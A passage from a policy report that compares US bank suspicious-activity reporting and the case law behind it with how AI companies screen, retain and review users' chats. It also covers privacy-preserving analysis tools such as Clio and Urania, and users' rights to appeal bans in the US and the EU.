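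The table separates the reasons for these restrictions. The last column is a judgment about what would happen if a company could cheaply and reliably tell harmless users from dangerous ones.

| Restriction | Who can't qualify | Main basis | Would better monitoring remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service in Iran and North Korea | People who live there | US sanctions, plus company policy | No |
| Service in China | People who live there | Company security policy; Chinese law | Probably not |
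| Anthropic's ownership rule | Firms with a majority owner in an unsupported region | Company security policy | Only in part, since a government could still put pressure on the owner |
| Identity checks | People without accepted documents, or unwilling to show them | Cost of detecting evasion and linking accounts | Largely |
| Vetted access for cyber and biology | People who can't document their work | Risk of severe misuse; difficulty of judging purpose | Largely |

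The companies' published regional and ownership limits are good evidence that these rules exclude people. There is very little evidence on how many honest users fail an identity check or a vetting application, or on who they are. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes approval rates by country, type of employer or reason for refusal. Anthropic's count of banned accounts doesn't fill this gap, because it leaves out people who never got an account.

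Researchers could adapt the method that Findley and colleagues used on banks. With AI companies' permission, they could submit pairs of applications for vetted access that describe the same security work and experience, one from an employee of a well-known company and one from an independent developer. They could also submit pairs that differ only in the applicant's country. A large gap in approval rates would show that reviewers were judging applicants by the group they belonged to.

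## Privacy, secrecy and the right to contest a decision

A restaurant owner whose bank closes her account may never learn why, and if the bank has reported her, US law forbids it to tell her. The courts approved the basis of this reporting system in the 1970s, when banks reported far less and police could not search the reports by computer. Monitoring private conversations raises legal questions that those rulings did not answer.

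### Two rulings from the 1970s

The Bank Secrecy Act made banks keep records of customers' transactions and report some of them to the government. In June 1972 several bank customers, a bank, the California Bankers Association and the American Civil Liberties Union sued to stop both practices. They relied mainly on the Fourth Amendment, which protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures. A lower court upheld the record-keeping requirement but struck down the reporting requirement for domestic transactions, because the act let the Treasury demand reports on almost every payment.

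The Supreme Court reversed that second part in California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974). The Court considered only the rules the Treasury had actually issued, and it found their requirement to report "abnormally large transactions in currency" reasonable. The Court also held that keeping records wasn't a seizure, because the bank was itself a party to each transaction and the government still needed legal process, such as a subpoena, to see the records.

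The Court did not decide whether the cash reports violated customers' rights. None of the customers claimed to have made a cash transaction above $10,000, so they had no standing to challenge the reports. The Court also noted that banks were free to tell customers about the reports.

Two years later, in *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a man whose bank records had helped convict him had no Fourth Amendment interest in those records. Federal agents investigating Mitch Miller's illegal whiskey distillery in Georgia had subpoenaed two banks, which gave them copies of his checks and deposit slips without telling him. The Court reasoned that these were the banks' business records, that checks "are not confidential communications", and that Miller, by voluntarily giving the banks his information, took the risk that they would pass it on. This reasoning became known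 as the third-party doctrine. The Court called the banks' failure to notify Miller "a neglect without legal consequences here, however unattractive it may be".

In United States v. Miller, the agents already suspected Miller, and their subpoenas covered less than four months of his account records. With a suspicious activity report (SAR), the bank chooses the suspect and sends the information before any investigator asks for it. The Supreme Court's reasoning in Miller seems to cover SARs too, but the justices were deciding a much narrower case.

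Congress responded with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which lets customers challenge some government requests for their bank records. A law review article, *The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978*, concluded that the act's purely procedural approach didn't protect customers adequately. The act also exempts SARs, as the Mercatus Center points out, so it doesn't help the restaurant owner.

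### Later challenges

The Supreme Court has since limited the third-party doctrine without overturning Miller. In 2018 it ruled that police conduct a search when they obtain a week of a suspect's location records from a phone company. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), it extended this ruling to two hours of location data held by Google. Police looking for a bank robber had used a warrant to find out whose phones were within 150 metres of the building.

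The Court reasoned that phone users don't share their location with Google in any ordinary sense, because they generate the data simply by using their phones. It compared the records to emails, documents and photographs, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on a company's servers. But it repeated its earlier view that location data differ in kind from bank records, so the ruling gives bank customers little direct help. The Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

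Opponents of financial monitoring have asked the Supreme Court to reconsider Miller. West Virginia and other states filed a brief asking it to recognise a right to privacy in financial records, or at least to rule that Miller doesn't cover "suspect-less dragnet searches" (West Virginia Attorney General, 2025). The case concerned tax officials' demand for customer records from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Court declined to hear it in June 2025, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to IRS summons for Coinbase* (2025). That left Miller in force without deciding the legal question.

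Challenges to particular reporting rules have had more success. FinCEN's first order for the southwest border lowered the cash-reporting threshold to $200. One small business expected its reports to rise from nine a week to 50,000, according to Anthony (2026), in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*. A Texas court found that the order "likely violates the Fourth Amendment" and temporarily blocked it. A California court issued a similar injunction. FinCEN then issued a new order with a higher threshold. The Institute for Justice, which represents some of the businesses, compares the monitoring to the general warrants that British officials used before American independence.

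A $200 threshold is hard to reconcile with the 1974 ruling, which approved reports on abnormally large sums. Anthony quotes two of the justices in that case, who warned that a significant extension of reporting would raise "substantial and difficult constitutional questions". Inflation has extended reporting without any new rule, since $10,000 bought only about a seventh as much in 2023 as in 1972.

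A Texas title company is challenging both the Bank Secrecy Act and a rule on reporting property purchases made without a loan, according to the Pacific Legal Foundation's *Federal lawsuit challenges Bank Secrecy Act and FinCEN Real Estate Rule*. In *Testimony of Carole House*, House (2026) told Congress that by May 2026 a court had struck down the property rule nationwide.

### Searches without a warrant

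The 1974 ruling relied partly on the requirement that the government use legal process to see a bank's records. Once a bank has filed a report, though, officials can search for it in FinCEN's database without a warrant. FinCEN says that 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies can use its search tool. It counted 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025, or about 175,000 a day, and tax investigators made 3.9 million of them. Many searches may be automatic checks of a name, so the total doesn't show how many people's reports an official read.

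Anthony argues that each of these searches should have required a warrant. In a survey by the Cato Institute, where he works, 83% of Americans said the government should need one to access their financial records. The question was about warrants in general, so it doesn't show how people would weigh privacy against a missed fraud or drug case. Anthony also reports that several police officers have used resources such as FinCEN's database to stalk former partners. Foreign governments can also exploit AML rules. An employee of the Anti-Corruption Foundation lost her US bank account after Russia labelled the foundation a terrorist organisation.

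Representative John Rose's Bank Privacy Reform Act would still require banks to keep records but would end automatic reporting to the government without a warrant. Anthony (2026), in *Questions for the Record*, supports this approach and adds a newer concern, that AI could read every report. That would remove a practical limit cited by some defenders of the system, who say it harms privacy less than it seems to because officials can't review all the reports.

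House, who used to work at FinCEN and the White House, argues that officials need financial records to trace drug money, freeze the assets of people who evade sanctions, and recover stolen funds. In her view, protecting privacy means that only people with lawful authority see the records, "not that records cease to exist".

The two sides disagree most about cases where police have no suspect yet. A warrant requires probable cause, meaning fairly strong evidence that police will find proof of a crime. They can't show this for someone they have never heard of, so under a warrant rule they would miss cases like the 11.7% of tax investigations that began with a bank report in fiscal 2025.

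Supporters of access also stress speed. A FinCEN program for tracing stolen money helped its partners freeze $182.2 million of the $362.6 million reported to it in fiscal 2025. Waiting for a warrant could give a thief time to move the money out of reach. But these cases begin with a known theft, so they don't justify searching reports about people no victim has accused.

Privacy as House defines it also depends on someone checking who looks at the records. Officials could be required to record a reason for every search, and an independent auditor could examine a sample. This would make it easier to catch an official who looks up a former partner, without delaying a fraud investigation.

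### What a bank may tell its customer

FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four banking regulators in September, gives three reasons for keeping a SAR secret from the person it describes. Disclosure could help suspects frustrate an investigation, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the people who file reports.

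The ban on telling customers about a suspicious activity report (SAR) must cover innocent customers too, since the bank doesn't know which ones are innocent. If banks reassured every customer they had not reported, customers who heard nothing could infer that they had been reported. According to the Mercatus Center, people are likely to find out about a SAR only if prosecutors charge them.

The ban covers the report but not the facts behind it. FinCEN and the other regulators explain that a bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of suspicious transactions, ask where the money came from, and tell a customer that it is closing her account because of suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. The restaurant owner's bank could therefore ask about her deposits of $9,500, $9,400 and $9,600. She might guess from the question that the bank has filed a SAR, but the regulators say that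 the facts alone don't reveal that a SAR exists.

Many banks had apparently been more cautious than the law required. The regulators issued the statement after commenters asked them to clarify how banks could be open with customers without breaking the secrecy rules. A bank's incentives are one-sided, as they are with reporting, because the bank may break the law if an employee says too much, whereas closing an account without explanation mainly harms the customer.

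The statement reduces the risk of speaking but doesn't change the law or require banks to give reasons. A bank that finds explanations expensive or awkward can still send the restaurant owner a letter closing her account without saying why. If it asked about the deposits first, she could show it her till receipts, and the bank might keep a good customer.

### When the record is a conversation

The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government, so an AI company that decides to scan its users' chats isn't conducting a search in the constitutional sense. It is less clear whether police need a warrant to demand those chats, because Miller and Chatrie suggest different answers.

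A chatbot company resembles the banks in Miller because it is a party to the exchange. Its model reads the user's message and writes the reply, whereas an email provider only delivers messages. But the Court in Miller also relied on the fact that checks aren't confidential communications, and a long conversation about a marriage or an illness plainly can be confidential. Chats are much more like the emails and documents that the Court mentioned in Chatrie, and they reveal more than most bank records do.

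Courts may still treat some typed text differently. According to Fallon, Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. A chatbot conversation can include a question that looks like a Google search followed by a message that looks like a diary entry. The later *Chatrie* decision makes a warrant requirement for chats more likely, but it concerned location data and didn't decide whether chats require a warrant.

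A separate federal law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from voluntarily disclosing their contents. One exception lets a provider give police a message if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI's policy on government requests uses much the same test. Anthropic's policy also mentions serious harm to property, which that exception doesn't cover, so the company might need another exception in such cases, such as the user's consent.

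It is unclear how far the act applies to chatbots. Congress wrote the act with companies that carry messages between people in mind, and it allows the intended recipient of a message to consent to its disclosure. If the chatbot company counts as the recipient, the act may hardly restrict it.

The Constitution also makes it hard for a law to require monitoring. The federal law on child sexual abuse material requires providers to report what they find, but says they don't have to search for it. If the government ordered a company to search private messages, a court could treat the company as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment would apply to its searches. If a reporting law rewards companies for not looking, Congress can't easily fix that by ordering them to read every chat.

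### European rights

The EU gives users more rights, although some of them don't suit chatbots well. Under the Digital Services Act, a company that stores content for users must normally give reasons when it removes the content or suspends an account for breaking the rules. It must state the facts, the rule it applied, whether software was involved and how the user can object. Larger platforms that spread content to the public must also accept complaints free of charge for at least six months, and can't use software alone to decide them. A user can then go to a certified outside body, though its decision isn't binding.

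These rules suit deleted social media posts better than private chats. Anthropic treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as covered by the act, so a user in Paris may have a right to reasons when Anthropic acts on one feature but not on another.

Unlike US law, the same act requires a company that stores users' content to promptly inform the authorities when it learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The act doesn't allow governments to impose a general duty to monitor, so here too a company has to report only what it happens to learn.

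The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to private chats as well. A company needs a legal basis for scanning them and must tell users about it. Users can generally ask for a copy of their data. If software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, the person affected can usually demand that a human reconsider it. A programmer who loses a tool she needs for paid work would have a better claim to this right than someone who uses a chatbot for recipes. European bank customers have the same general rights, but AML law there bans tipping off, so they can't find out about a report by requesting their data.

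### Who reads the chats and how long they last

Anthropic can run several classifiers at once on an ongoing conversation, each designed to detect a particular type of harm. Staff may then read what the classifiers flag, and OpenAI's staff may also read flagged content.

A flag can also change how long a company keeps a conversation. Under rules that Anthropic published in 2025, it normally removed a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deleted it. If a classifier had flagged the chat as a violation, Anthropic could keep it for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. If a classifier mistakenly flagged a novelist's scene about a poisoning, Anthropic could therefore keep a copy for up to two years even if the novelist deleted the chat.

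Deleting everything quickly would make appeals harder to judge. If the company banned the novelist, the person handling her appeal would need the original scene to see that it was fiction. A company could instead keep flagged chats until the deadline for an appeal has passed, but delete them sooner if a reviewer has cleared them.

There is little direct evidence on whether people write less freely when they know someone may read their chats. The closest evidence is about what people read. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after newspapers revealed mass surveillance by US intelligence in June 2013. Other events may have contributed to the fall, and looking up a public article is very different from confiding in a chatbot. Still, most of those readers presumably had innocent reasons for looking.

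The effect on chatbot users could be larger, because they reveal more. It could also be smaller, because many may treat a chatbot as a diary, as the Florida woman did, and never think about who might read it. A company could test the effect by showing some new users a prominent notice about human review and others the usual terms, then comparing how often each group discussed health, crime or family problems. Staff would not need to read the chats.

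### Studying chats without reading them

In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a tool for this kind of analysis. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups that come from too few people, because a description of two users' chats could reveal who they are. Finally, a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might see the description "help with revising crime fiction" but not the conversations behind it.

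Anthropic tested Clio on almost 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, and Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. This shows that Clio can describe what a large population is doing, but it could still miss a rare topic by including it in a larger group. Clio's privacy protection depends on models following instructions. A summary could leave out a patient's name but include a rare disease and a small town, which together might identify the patient.

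Google researchers proposed a stricter method, Urania, in 2025. It uses differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results would be almost the same if any one person's conversation were missing. Unlike Clio, Urania therefore has a mathematical limit on what its results can reveal about one person. The noise also hides detail, especially about small groups.

Such tools can improve monitoring without identifying anyone. Clio helped Anthropic find groups that its classifiers had wrongly flagged, including job seekers who uploaded their own CVs and players discussing combat in Dungeons & Dragons. But Clio can't stop an attack without someone being identified. If it reported that 40 people had asked how to get a gun into a school, the police would need to know which of them was dangerous and where that person lived. To tell them, the company would have to keep a link between the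 summary and the account. A system with strict differential privacy is designed to hide the one unusual person investigators want to find.

A company can reveal identities in stages. Under the warrant in Chatrie, Google first gave police anonymous location data for 19 phone users, then more data on nine of them, and finally the names of three. An AI company could similarly show reviewers a flagged passage without a name, then the surrounding conversation, and finally the account, but only if they still judged the threat credible. Most innocent users would then remain anonymous to the reviewers.

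The Chatrie data also show the limits of this approach. The data revealed people's trips to homes, a school and a hospital before police learned any names. Chats can reveal more, since a user may mention an employer, a street and a child's name in a single message.

### What a customer or user can contest

The table compares an American bank customer with an AI user in the United States and one in the EU. It covers ordinary cases, and the EU column applies only to features that fall under the Digital Services Act.

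| | US bank customer | AI user in the US | AI user in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a closed account | The bank may give them but generally doesn't have to | Company policy decides | Required, with some exceptions |
| Appeal | Only if the bank offers one | OpenAI and Anthropic offer one | A legal right on larger platforms |
| Outside review | Regulators inspect the bank, but nobody hears the customer's side of a SAR | A court, if the user has a legal claim | A certified body on larger platforms, or a court |
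| Notice of a report to the authorities | Forbidden for a SAR | No general right | No general right |

AI users can contest a ban more easily than bank customers can contest an account closure, but an appeal is much more useful to someone who knows what they are accused of. If OpenAI told the man who asked about a security desk which message had led to his ban, he could send the company the thriller chapter he was working on. If it told him only that he had broken the rules on violence, he would have to guess what to explain.

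Detailed reasons also help people who want to avoid detection. A reseller with 20,000 accounts could collect thousands of explanations and work out what triggers the monitoring. An independent reviewer could see the evidence without passing it on, question the company and order it to restore an account.

The same arrangement could work for SARs. The restaurant owner could ask an independent official to check whether FinCEN held a report about her and to correct any mistakes in it. The official would send her the same reply whether or not a report existed, saying only that the check was complete. Under EU law, data protection authorities can already make this kind of check on some police files.
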